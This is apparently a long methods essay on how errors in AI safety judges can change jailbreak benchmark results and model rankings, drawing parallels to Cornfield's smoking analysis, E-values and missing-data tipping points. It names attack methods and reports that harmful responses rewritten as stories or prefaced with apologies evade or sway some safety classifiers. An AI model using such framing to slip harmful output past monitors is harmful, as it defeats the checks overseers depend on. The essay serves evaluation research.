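*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 37 language models on disguised harmful requests from ten countries, written in each country's main language. Ten international models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude-4.6-Opus, each answered 450 prompts per country, or 4,500 in all. The other 27 models were local, and each answered only the 450 prompts for its own country. The judge was GPT-5.2. Among the international models, the flagged rate (the paper's "attack success rate") ranged from 2.8% for Claude-4.5-Sonnet to 98.8% for Mistral-Large-3.

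One native speaker in each of seven countries labelled 100 responses to check the judge. The judge agreed with 82.9% of these 700 labels, so it was wrong on about one response in six if the human labels are correct. Choi and colleagues then tested whether errors at this rate could have changed their findings.

### A thousand rounds of random flips

In each of 1,000 simulations, the team randomly flipped some of the judge's labels and ranked the models again. It based the flip rates on the observed disagreement between the judge and the human labellers. It also tried higher rates, and in one setting it doubled the assumed rates for five countries outside its original validation set. The team compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The mean correlation was between 0.933 and 0.975.

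Most of this stability comes from the design of the test. Suppose the program flips 17% of all labels, whichever way they point. A model with a flagged rate of p then gets a new rate that averages

0.17 + 0.66p

The same misclassification equation applies here, with the judge's original labels in place of the truth. Models at 10% and 20% move to 23.6% and 30.2%, which are closer together but in the same order. Like any error the models share, the flips can reverse the order only by chance.

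Each model has 4,500 responses, so random flips would rarely change the order of the ten international models. Even the closest pair, GPT-5.4 at 47.1% and Gemini-3-Flash at 50.0%, would swap places in fewer than 1% of runs at a flip rate of 17%. A ranking of these ten models alone should therefore have given a mean correlation above 0.99. The paper doesn't specify which models it ranked, but the lower correlations suggest that they included the local models. In a ranking of 27 models, a correlation of 0.933 means that a typical model moved about three places.

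If the simulations did rank local models, the setting with doubled rates is the most informative because it gives models from different countries different error rates. A model with a true rate of 10% in a country with 34% flips would average 37.2%, and would look worse than a model with a true rate of 20% in a country with 17% flips, which would average 30.2%. Even this setting doesn't cover a judge that treats two models differently on the same prompts. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their results "do not rule out systematic bias".

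The simulations also tested the finding that local models with low flagged rates often gave irrelevant or incoherent replies instead of refusing. The correlation between a model's flagged rate and its rate of such replies was −0.810 before the flips. After them it averaged −0.806, and it stayed below −0.766 in every run. But a correlation doesn't change when every model's flagged rate shrinks by the same factor, so flips applied equally to all models could hardly have weakened it.

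### How lopsided the errors would have to be

The published rates are enough to calculate a tipping point for GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The judge flagged about 2,120 of GPT-5.4's responses and 2,250 of Gemini-3-Flash's, a difference of 130. If the judge was wrong on 17% of the 9,000 responses, it made about 1,540 errors. Missed harm from GPT-5.4 and false alarms on Gemini-3-Flash make GPT-5.4 look safer by comparison, while the opposite errors favor Gemini-3-Flash.

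If the errors are evenly split, they cancel out. If about 835 of them (54%) help GPT-5.4 and 705 (46%) help Gemini-3-Flash, the two models have the same harm rate. Nothing in the simulations makes such a split implausible.

Human labels could settle the question, but only in large numbers. If the judge raises no false alarms, the models tie when its sensitivity is 0.85 for GPT-5.4 and 0.90 for Gemini-3-Flash. A tester would need about 680 human-labelled harmful responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Choi and colleagues had 700 labelled responses across all models, and they report the judge's agreement with humans only as a pooled figure.

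A ranking is much harder to reverse when the models' flag rates are far apart. The judge flagged 18.1% of Qwen3.5-397B's responses and 92.0% of Llama-4-Maverick's. If the two models had the same harm rate, this gap would be a weighted average of the differences between them in the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, so at least one of those differences would have to be at least 73.9 percentage points. Readers can trust that Llama-4-Maverick complied with far more of these requests than Qwen3.5-397B, but the order of GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash is undecided.

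The team also had two other models, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-397B, judge 500 of the human-labelled responses. The three judges agreed well beyond chance. However, two of them are also among the ranked models, and comparing judges would reveal a quirk of one judge but not a mistake that all three make. The four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, were nearly unanimous on several of the harmful requests and still consistently disagreed with the human labels.

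### Raising the error rate in steps

Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, came closer to finding a tipping point, because they raised the judge's error rate in steps and reported how often each of four findings held. Their study, which isn't about safety, uses AI judges to trace whether the person or the AI model contributed each requirement in 638 logs of people working with AI models. They corrupted between 5% and 30% of the judge's outputs at random, repeating this 300 times at each rate.

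Three findings held in every trial. The fourth, that more of the user's requirements show the AI model's indirect influence as a conversation goes on, held in 97% of trials at an error rate of 15%, 93% at 20% and 86% at 30%.

Kim and colleagues call all four findings intact because each survived at least 50% of trials. That criterion is lenient, since a finding that survives only half the trials is as likely to disappear as to remain. If a finding had to survive 95% of trials, the fourth would tip at an error rate between 15% and 20%. A manual check found errors in only about 3% to 8% of the judge's outputs, so the fourth finding also passes the stricter test, at least for random errors.

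Real errors may be less random than these swaps. Six of the nine mistakes that the check found in the influence labels credited the wrong party. In the type of case the paper describes, the judge credited the user with a requirement that the AI model had worked out. Random swaps move credit in both directions, so they can't show what happens if most mistakes wrongly credit the user.

### An order that reversed after correction

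*A Coin Flip for Safety* ranks attack methods, which are ways of getting a model to comply with a harmful request, but the same arithmetic applies to ranking models. It tested direct prompting, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, PAIR and best-of-N on four openly available models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 flagged responses, including at least 105 for each combination of method and model.

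On Gemma-3-1B, the smallest of the four models, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate. The audit then multiplied each method's rate by the judge's precision on that method, and best-of-N dropped to last place. The following invented figures show how that can happen:

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 90% | 60% |
| Judge's precision | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Rate after correction | 27% | 36% |

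The order reverses whenever

precision on Y / precision on X > reported rate of X / reported rate of Y

Here the ratio of the precisions is 2 and the ratio of the reported rates is 1.5. With Y's precision fixed at 0.6, the tipping precision for X is 0.4, so X stays ahead if more than 40% of its flagged successes are real.

Low precision on the top method is evidence of differential error. If the judge had the same sensitivity and false-positive rate on both methods, the method with more flags would also have higher precision, because it would have produced more harmful responses and fewer harmless ones.

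The scoring rule can produce this kind of error even if the judge treats every response alike. Evaluations usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any response to the request. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, an attack that produces 100 independent harmless responses has a 63% chance of being counted as a success, compared with 1% for an attack that produces only one. Methods that collect more responses per request will therefore have more false successes.

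### What the corrected order depends on

The corrected order also has tipping points, one of which comes from the small number of labels. If each precision in the invented example came from 105 labels, the 95% interval for their ratio would run from about 1.4 to 2.8, which includes the tipping ratio of 1.5. Moving the edge of the interval to 1.5 would take about 140 labels per method.

The number of flagged responses behind each success also matters. If the judge's precision is 0.3, meaning that 30% of the responses it flags are harmful, the chance that at least one of three flagged responses is harmful is 66%, assuming independence. At a precision of 0.6, it is 94%. If every success in the example rested on three flags, the corrected rates would be 59% for X and 56% for Y, and X would be ahead again. Flagged responses to the same request are probably alike, which would make the extra flags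 less informative. The audit recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

Missed harm is the hardest problem to fix because people labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) recommends that papers report both precision and sensitivity on a human-labelled sample, but the correction it recommends uses only precision, so it removes false alarms without adding back the harm that the judge missed.

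In the invented example, missed harm could hardly change the result. The judge left only 10% of X's attempts unflagged, so X's true rate is at most 37%, while Y's is at least 36%. Missed harm is a serious threat to the result when success is rare. Suppose the reported rates were 9% for X and 6% for Y, with the same precisions as before, so that the corrected rates were 2.7% and 3.6%. If 2% of X's unflagged attempts and 1% of Y's were harmful, both methods would have a true rate of about 4.5%.

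The audit measured the judges' near-chance accuracy on 2,746 flagged responses. Because it labelled only flagged responses, that result also understates how accurate the judges would be in ordinary use. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1,000 of 10,000 responses, and another judge is right on half of those and on 98% of the rest. That judge is 50% accurate on the flagged responses but 93% accurate on all 10,000. Its errors on the flagged responses could still determine a ranking.

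Because the audit swapped its percentages for harmful and harmless responses, a reader who took the printed 78% as the judge's precision would correct a reported success rate of 90% to about 70%. The true share of 22% gives about 20%. The 78% also contradicts the paper's remark that the counts fall as the human scores rise from 1 to 5. Scores of 3 and above count as harmful, so harmful responses can't make up more than 60% of the sample.

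### Counting labels instead of error rates

A tipping point can also be the number of labels that must be removed to change a result. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the top model on a leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' responses, removing two of 57,477 votes was enough to move GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. These votes express general preferences, not safety judgments.

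The leaderboard uses a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a score θᵢ and sets the chance that model i beats model j at

1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

A loss to a much weaker model is very unlikely under this formula, so it lowers the loser's score more than a loss to an equal. Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. The two votes they removed were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Refitting confirms that removing these votes changes the order, but the search is approximate and can miss a smaller set that would also change it.

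The size of the count depends heavily on the leaderboard:

| Leaderboard | Who voted | Votes removed to change the top model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench's ranking is sturdier, which Huang and colleagues suggest may be because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators. Neither rankings based on human votes nor those based on AI votes were consistently more fragile.

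Random flips show the effect of typical errors with no consistent direction, whereas this method picks the votes that change the ranking most. Because two votes out of 57,477 were enough to change which model came first, the top two were practically tied, but this doesn't show that the wrong one was ranked first.

By the same measure, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash would tie in *XL-SafetyBench* if someone removed about 250 of Gemini-3-Flash's flagged responses, or 2.7% of the 9,000 from both models. That share is similar to the one for human votes on MT-bench, but well below a judge's error rate of 17%. The ranking is also harder to check than the one on Chatbot Arena, where anyone can read the two decisive votes and decide whether they were reasonable. Every flag counts equally in a ranking by flagged rate, so no small set of labels is more worth rereading than the rest, and a tester has to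 check a random sample from each model.

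## Smoking, missing trial data and the methods of causal inference

By the 1950s, several large studies had found that smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke, so smokers might have differed from non-smokers in some other way that caused the cancer. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, suggested that a gene might both make people want to smoke and make them prone to lung cancer. People took such arguments seriously because, as Greenhouse (2009) recalls in *Cornfield, Epidemiology and Causality*, many scientists trusted observational studies less than experiments.

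Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues (1959) showed in *Smoking and lung cancer* that if smoking itself were harmless, Fisher's gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain smokers' higher rate of lung cancer. Statisticians call this kind of calculation a sensitivity analysis, which is unrelated to a judge's sensitivity.

### Nine times as common

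The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k, and smoking does nothing. Let g₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and g₀ the share of non-smokers who do. If people without the gene have a risk of 1 unit, the average risk among smokers is 1 + g₁(k − 1), and the average among non-smokers is 1 + g₀(k − 1). A study would then observe a risk ratio of

[1 + g₁(k − 1)] / [1 + g₀(k − 1)]

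As k grows, this ratio rises towards g₁/g₀ but never reaches it. However dangerous the gene is, it must therefore be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a ninefold ratio. Even if every smoker carried it, fewer than one in nine non-smokers could.

A tester who sets the judge's false-positive rate to zero uses the same method, because this gives one of two unknowns the value that most favours the critic.

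Cornfield and colleagues wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested". The gene would need an even stronger link to heavy smoking, because heavy smokers' risk of lung cancer was about 60 times that of non-smokers, according to Zwahlen (2009) in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*. It would have to be more than 60 times as common among heavy smokers as among non-smokers.

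Researchers also measured some of the traits that smokers were supposed to have. *On the Origin of Risk Relativism* (Poole, 2010) describes a study by Abraham Lilienfeld, one of Cornfield's co-authors, that asked people how often they felt like smashing things for no good reason. Answering "very often" had the strongest association with smoking of all the "neurotic traits" in the study, but it was only 2.6 times as common among smokers, far too little to explain a ninefold risk.

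In Fisher's twin data, 24% of identical pairs differed in their smoking habits, compared with 51% of fraternal pairs, which suggests that genes influence smoking. Schield (1999), in *Simpson's Paradox and Cornfield's Conditions*, compares this two-to-one ratio with the required nine-to-one but concedes that it is a different kind of ratio. The twin figures don't show how common any gene is among smokers and non-smokers, so they can't establish whether Cornfield's condition is met.

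Schield also quotes the statistician Paul Rosenbaum on what was new in the argument. Critics could say that a hidden cause might explain the result of any observational study, and Cornfield's condition replaced that general warning with a specific number for each study. The number doesn't rule out a hidden cause. In a commentary that Schield reproduces elsewhere, the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke points out that a large risk ratio only makes likely hidden causes hard to find, and that a small ratio may be free of confounding even though possible causes are easy to imagine. Similarly, a low tipping point for a judge doesn't show that the tester's conclusion is wrong.

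The calculation was also only part of the case against smoking. Zwahlen notes that Cornfield and colleagues drew on animal experiments, trends in the population and the higher risk among heavier smokers. They also tested a rival explanation from Joseph Berkson, who suspected that the non-smokers in the studies were unusually healthy when they joined. If he was right, the gap between smokers and non-smokers should have shrunk over the years, but it grew.

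### Ratios, differences and false diagnoses

Cornfield and colleagues thought that ratios were better than differences for deciding whether an association was causal. Poole argues that they overlooked a useful test. If a hidden trait explains the whole difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers, then

difference in risk = (extra risk for people with the trait) × (g₁ − g₀)

The trait can't raise the risk by more than 100 percentage points, so the difference in how common it is must be at least as large as the difference in risk.

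This would have helped with coronary artery disease, where smokers' risk was only 1.7 times that of non-smokers. Bad temper was 2.6 times as common among smokers, so the ratio test could not exclude it as the explanation. But only 2.0% of smokers and 0.8% of non-smokers had the trait, a difference of 1.2 points. In a large American study, smokers' risk of dying from coronary disease was 1.3 points higher than non-smokers', so bad temper could not have explained the whole difference even if everyone who had it had died of the disease. Poole conjectures that researchers took longer to agree on smoking's role in heart disease because they missed this. The US Surgeon General did not call the link causal without qualification until 1979.

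Cornfield and colleagues also considered false-positive diagnoses in their 1959 paper. These affect a comparison of smokers and non-smokers in the same way that false alarms affect a comparison of two models. In Poole's example, the true risks are 2% and 1%, and doctors wrongly diagnose 2% of healthy people in both groups, so the recorded risks are 3.96% and 2.98%. The difference is still about one percentage point, but the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.3. Cornfield and colleagues counted this as an advantage of the ratio. Poole finds that odd, because the difference stays nearly correct.

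### The E-value

Cornfield's proof concerns only the link between the gene and smoking. To explain the observed ratio, the gene must also multiply the risk of cancer by a factor k greater than nine, because the observed ratio can never exceed k. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls the two conditions the classical Cornfield inequalities, though Poole finds no proof of the second in the 1959 paper and traces it to later work.

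Meeting both conditions exactly isn't enough. If 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, and it multiplies the risk by ten, the observed ratio is only 4.8. Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele therefore combined the two links. Let a be the ratio of the gene's frequency in smokers to its frequency in non-smokers, and b the factor by which it multiplies the risk. The largest risk ratio that the gene can produce by itself is

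a·b / (a + b − 1)

A gene with b = 10 would need a = 81 to produce a ninefold risk. It would have to be present in every smoker and in about 1.2% of non-smokers.

*Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021) says Cornfield's original result was for a yes-or-no factor. The combined bound holds whatever form the hidden cause takes, according to *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015). The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines both links among people with the same measured characteristics. If a study has adjusted for age, for example, the hidden cause must be this strong among people of the same age.

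VanderWeele and Ding (2017) reduced the bound to one number, the E-value, by making the two links equally strong. Setting a = b and the bound equal to the observed risk ratio RR gives a² = RR(2a − 1), and solving for a gives

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 9, the E-value is 17.5. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* uses a study by Hammond and Horn with a risk ratio of 10.73 and a 95% interval from 8.02 to 14.36. The E-value is about 20.9 for the estimate and 15.5 for the lower confidence limit. A hidden cause that was 20.9 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 20.9 could be just strong enough to explain away the estimate.

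For a risk ratio of 1.5, the formula gives 1.5 + √0.75 = 2.37. The links don't have to be equal, so a hidden cause could also have links of 2 and 3, or of 1.6 and 9. However strong one link is, the other must be above 1.5, which is Cornfield's condition again.

VanderWeele and Li's threshold for differential judge error, by contrast, was 1.5 for the same ratio. It is lower because measurement bias acts through one link, so a difference in the judge's sensitivity can produce the whole ratio by itself. A confounder acts through two links, which weakens its effect. If both links are 1.5, it can produce a ratio of at most 1.125. For the confidence limit of 1.26, the threshold for judge error is 1.26, while the E-value is 1.83.

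Differences in prompts can confound the comparison when testers compare models on their users' own requests, but not when both models answer the same prompts. Suppose risky requests are 2.37 times as likely as ordinary ones to lead to harm, and they make up all of model B's traffic but only 42% of model A's. B's harm rate would then be 1.5 times A's, even if the models were equally safe and the judge were perfect.

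### Contour plots with yardsticks

An E-value of 2.37 means little to readers who don't know how strong confounders usually are in the field. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) deal with this by plotting the strength of measured variables next to the strength a hidden variable would need to overturn the result. Their method applies to studies that use linear regression to estimate a treatment's effect on an outcome while adjusting for measured variables such as age.

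The horizontal axis of their contour plot is the share of the remaining variation in treatment that the hidden confounder explains, after adjustment for the measured covariates. The vertical axis is the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains, after adjustment for the treatment as well. If these shares are R_D and R_Y, the confounder can shift the estimate by

standard error × √df × √[R_Y·R_D / (1 − R_D)]

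where df is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of fitted coefficients. Each contour joins the pairs of shares that leave the same adjusted estimate.

Suppose an estimate is four times its standard error, with 800 degrees of freedom. The estimate reaches zero when R_Y·R_D/(1 − R_D) equals 16/800, or 0.02. To bring it to zero, a confounder that explains 5% of the treatment must explain 38% of the outcome, and one that explains 10% of the treatment must explain 18% of the outcome. If the two shares are equal, both must be about 13%. The contour is a curve, unlike the straight tipping line for a judge, because the formula multiplies the two links.

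The plot also shows where a hidden confounder would lie if it were as strong as a measured covariate, or several times as strong. In the example, suppose age explains 1% of the treatment and 10% of the outcome. A hidden confounder as strong as age would remove about 22% of the estimate. One whose shares were both four times as large would remove about 91%, and one whose shares were both five times as large would remove all of it. Cinelli and Hazlett's formula for such multiples is slightly more exact. Readers must then decide whether the study could have missed something almost five times as strong as age.

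This is a more familiar question than whether 13% is a lot, but the answer depends on which covariates the study measured. If they were all trivial, a hidden confounder could easily be five times as strong. Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur about violence and attitudes to peace. They compare hidden confounders with gender because they can argue that few other variables would matter as much.

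As benchmarks, a tester can mark on a judge's tipping plot the error rates measured for that judge on other sets of responses. A judge with a measured sensitivity of 80% would be well above the tipping sensitivity of 60% for 60 flags in 10,000 responses, but Eiras and colleagues found that changes in style lowered sensitivity by up to 24 points, which could put the judge just below the tipping point.

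### Shifting the missing outcomes

Some patients drop out of clinical trials, and those who leave may be doing worse than those who stay. Analysts usually fill in the missing outcomes with predictions from what they know about each patient. This works if patients with missing outcomes fare the same, on average, as patients with the same recorded characteristics who stayed. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Analysts can't test it with the trial data, as *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* points out, because the outcomes they would need are the missing ones.

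An analyst could avoid the assumption by filling in the missing data with the worst possible outcomes and then with the best, but the range is often too wide to be useful. In one constructed example from that paper, about 21% of outcomes are missing and a treatment raises the risk of a bad outcome by 17 percentage points. The range runs from a reduction of 7 points to an increase of 35. This approach would not work for an AI judge, because if 60 of 10,000 responses are flagged and nothing is known about the other 9,940, the harm rate could be almost anything.

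In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst fills in the missing outcomes as usual, makes them all worse by a fixed amount δ, and estimates the treatment effect again. The analyst then repeats this with larger values of δ until the conclusion no longer holds.

*A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* illustrates this with simulated data on 8,000 patients who rate their own health from 0 to 100. Treated patients score about 1.2 points higher after a year. The analysis lowers the missing scores by δ in the treatment group and by δ/3 in the control group. This gives the two tipping points mentioned earlier, about 4.7 points for the confidence limit and 7.2 for the estimate.

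The tipping point depends heavily on the factor of one-third, which the study calls illustrative. If missing patients were equally common in both groups and the analysis lowered their scores equally, the estimate would not change, just as judge errors shared by two models can't reverse the models' order. If the analysis lowered only the treated patients' scores, the tipping point would fall from 7.2 to roughly 5.

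The tipping point also depends on which patients count as missing. Only 3,829 of the 8,000 had complete scores. If the analysis had shifted all the others, the estimate would have fallen by about 0.35 points for each point of δ and reached zero at a δ of about 3.5. It fell by about 0.17 points instead, which fits shifting only the 924 patients who answered at the start and later dropped out. The analysis seems not to have shifted the 2,928 patients who never answered, 37% of the total.

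The study's benchmark is the difference between responders and non-responders, which is 4 to 6 points. A tipping point of 3.5 would fall below that range, so it would be plausible that the whole effect could disappear.

The 4 to 6 points are doubtful as well. The study derives them from differences of 0.16 to 0.27 standard deviations in characteristics such as age and other illnesses, but doesn't show the conversion. It gives a standard deviation of about 8 points for the health score, so those differences would amount to only 1 to 2 points. The predictions may also have already accounted for these characteristics, whereas δ is the difference that remains.

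Because the data are simulated, the true effect is known to be 0.8 points, so the conclusion that the treatment helps was correct, even though it is "sensitive" under the study's classification scheme. A δ of about 2.5 would bring the estimate down to the true effect, although chance could also explain the gap. In a second simulation with a true effect of 4 points, the estimate reached zero only at a δ of 30.5, an implausible difference in most clinical settings.

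Few researchers who use patient registries do tipping-point analysis. The study examined 61 registry papers from 2018 to 2024 that discussed missing data. None reported a tipping point, and 24 didn't state how missing data were handled.

### The counterparts for an AI judge

A tester who takes a judge's flags at face value is also filling in missing data, because nobody has checked the 9,940 unflagged responses and the tester counts them all as harmless. Worsening that assumption by δ means assuming that a share δ of them are harmful. With no false alarms, the tipping sensitivity of 0.60 corresponds to a δ of 0.4%, or 40 missed harmful responses.

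The table sets the judge beside the two older problems. The smoking figures are from Hammond and Horn's study.

| | Smoking and lung cancer | Missing patients | AI judge and a harm-rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed result | Smokers have 10.7 times the risk | Treated patients score 1.2 points higher | The judge flags 0.6% of responses |
| Conclusion | Smoking causes lung cancer | The treatment helps | The harm rate is below 1% |
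| Convenient assumption | No hidden common cause | Missing patients do as well as predicted | Unflagged responses are harmless |
| Bias parameters | How much more common the hidden cause is among smokers, and how much it raises the risk | δ, in points on the health scale | Sensitivity and false-positive rate |
| Value given to the second unknown | Unlimited effect on the risk | One-third of δ for the control group | No false positives |
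| Tipping point for the estimate | 10.7 times as common | 7.2 points | Sensitivity of 0.60 |
| Tipping point for the confidence limit | 8.0 times as common | About 4.7 points | Sensitivity of 0.74 |
| Yardstick | Bad temper, 2.6 times as common | Known differences, put at 4 to 6 points | Error rates on other labelled responses |

The smoking and judge examples set the second unknown to the value worst for the conclusion. The registry example uses a guess, so its tipping point is less cautious than the others.

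### Buying the missing information

Unlike a hidden confounder, judge error is something a tester can pay people to measure. Cornfield and colleagues couldn't measure Fisher's gene because nobody knew which gene it was, so they could only argue that its effect would have to be implausibly strong. Missing patient data falls in between, because a registry can telephone some of the people who never returned their forms, but others will have died or will refuse to answer.

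The unflagged responses, however, are usually still on file. If people read a random sample of about 720 of the 9,940 and find nothing harmful, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 40 are harmful, which keeps the harm rate under the limit. The tester doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity to do this.

Even a good judge would often fail such a strict check. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 would have missed 15 harmful responses, and the readers would have only about a one-in-three chance of finding none of them. Reading about 2,150 responses and allowing up to four harmful ones raises the judge's chance of passing to about 80%. This check covers only the harm rate in these 10,000 responses, so a claim about the model's future responses would also have to allow for sampling error.

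Some uncertainty remains even after the tester has paid for labels. Human readers can disagree about what counts as harmful, just as the two annotators of the ordering agent disagreed about defects. Privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading the responses that matter most. Users will send requests next month that nobody can label today, and the judge may do worse on those. Much like Cornfield, the tester has to argue about what is plausible for these remaining errors.

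Labels are available, so it also matters who should have to produce them. Schield holds that Cornfield's condition moved the burden of proof onto those who denied that smoking caused cancer, since they now had to name a strong enough alternative explanation. Poole places the burden on whoever draws strong conclusions from data that may be biased, and observes that researchers in the 1950s accepted this burden when they measured smokers' temperaments. Poole's rule suits AI judges better, because usually the tester has the unflagged responses and outside critics don't.

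## How readers judge whether the error rates are plausible

In the constructed case of 60 flags in 10,000 responses, the model stays under the 1% limit if the judge catches more than 60% of harmful responses, or more than 74% if the claim has to hold with 95% confidence. To use those thresholds, readers need some idea of how good AI judges are. The best guide is a set of human labels from the same evaluation. Without those labels, readers can look at how judges have performed on similar responses and ask whether anything about this model's responses would make the judge worse than usual.

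### Human labels from the same evaluation

Suppose people labelled 50 responses from the evaluation as harmful, and the judge flagged 45 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.79 to 0.96 (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The lower limit of 0.79 is above both tipping points. If the long-run flagged rate is also at its upper limit of 0.744%, the harm rate is 0.95%, so the model still passes.

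Suppose people have also labelled 500 harmless responses and the judge flagged one. The interval for the false-positive rate f then runs from 0.04% to 1.1%. On the contour plot, the two intervals form a rectangle that contains the judge's true rates about 90% of the time. The flagged rate rules out most of the rectangle's right-hand half, because false alarms there would outnumber all the responses the judge flagged.

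Readers only need to check the corner of the rectangle where sensitivity and f are both lowest. The corrected harm rate is highest there, so if that corner lies above the tipping line, the whole rectangle does. Here the harm rate at that corner is 0.72%. For the claim that harm is present, readers check the edge with the highest f instead. For a ranking, they use the lowest rates for the model that looks safer and the highest rates for the other.

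Finding 50 harmful responses is difficult. If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and raises no false alarms, the 60 responses it flagged imply about 67 harmful ones in the whole evaluation, so people would have to read about 7,500 random responses to find 50. By then they would know the harm rate without the judge. Testers can instead collect harmful responses using prompts designed to provoke them, but those responses would not come from the evaluation itself.

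The judge's own labels can reduce the number of cases people must label, though often not by much. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if a judge is correct no more often than the evaluated model gets a good score, even unlimited labels from it, with any unbiased correction, help no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

In a safety test, the model's score is its share of harmless responses, which is also how often a judge that never flagged anything would be right. Each correct flag adds one right answer and each false flag removes one, so a judge does no better than that score, and the limit applies, whenever at least half of its flags are false. The limit assumes that people label a random sample, and Dorner and colleagues say that cleverer sampling may do somewhat better.

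### Judges measured on other data

Eiras and colleagues tested four openly available safety judges on 100 responses from a public benchmark, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. They then had a language model rewrite the responses as stories and tested the judges again.

| Judge | Sensitivity, original | False-positive rate, original | Sensitivity, as stories | False-positive rate, as stories |
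|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

On the original responses, three of the four judges are well above the tipping sensitivities of 0.60 and 0.74, and ShieldGemma is below both. So a reader who knew only that the tester had used "a safety classifier" would have some reason to doubt the pass. These figures may also overstate the judges' sensitivity, because Eiras and colleagues suspect that developers trained some of the judges on this dataset or very similar data.

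The false-positive rates can't apply to the constructed case, because even the lowest is well above the flagged rate of 0.6%. Harmless responses in this dataset are probably harder to recognize as harmless than ordinary ones, because many answer requests for something harmful.

If the false-positive rate changes this much between datasets, the sensitivity may change too. Harmful responses in a benchmark may be more blatant than those in ordinary traffic, and a judge that rarely flags anything may also miss more harmful responses. A sensitivity from another dataset is therefore useful mainly when it is far from the tipping point. WildGuard's sensitivity of 0.98 is far above the tipping point of 0.60, but a sensitivity of 0.70 would be close to it.

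Lee and colleagues plotted the sensitivity and specificity of seven recent judges, including Claude-Opus-4.6, at predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough for its corrected labels to beat a direct count using the same number of human labels. By the paper's formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity meets that standard when both are about 85%, so none of the seven can have had both rates above that level.

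That is less of a problem for safety testing than it sounds, because people disagree about which answer is better, and a judge can't match votes that are partly a matter of taste. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met the standard. The judge's rates evidently depend on the task as well as the judge, so GPT-5.4's specificity of 96.8% at matching peer-review comments in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* is also of limited use here.

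### Response style and apologies

A judge's average error rates are a poor guide if the new responses differ in a way known to confuse judges. Eiras and colleagues tested this in the rewriting experiment. They had people relabel the rewritten responses, and the new labels matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the responses were as harmful as before.

The HarmBench classifier missed six of the 50 harmful responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories, a difference that chance can't easily explain. WildGuard's misses rose from one to six, which is weaker evidence of a real change with so few responses. LLaMA Guard's sensitivity hardly changed, but it raised more false alarms. Rewriting the responses as bullet points had little effect on any judge's sensitivity. A formal news style noticeably reduced only the HarmBench classifier's sensitivity, to 0.76.

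The HarmBench classifier originally caught 44 of 50 harmful responses, which gives a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.94 for its sensitivity. Its sensitivity on stories was 0.64, below that interval. The interval accounts for chance in which 50 responses people labeled, but not for a change in the style of the responses.

Style can also affect a ranking. Suppose model A writes its harmful responses as stories and model B writes them plainly. If the judge flags 2% of A's responses and 3% of B's, with no false alarms, the order reverses when its sensitivity for A is less than two-thirds of its sensitivity for B. ShieldGemma's ratio is 0.60, so style alone would reverse the order. The HarmBench classifier's ratio is 0.73, which is slightly too high. But three of the four judges also raised fewer false alarms on stories, which would make A look even safer.

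Apologies have a similar effect on some judges. In *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), 11 AI judges decided which of two responses was safer. In one test, the responses were identical except that one began with an apology, as if the model were about to refuse. The right answer was a tie, but with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version had a net win rate of 97%.

In a second test, closer to ordinary use, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of responses from two different models and added the apology to all of one model's responses. This raised that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Most judges favoured apologies, but Command R shifted 8 points against them. Longer wording made almost no difference, although people often suspect judges of favouring it.

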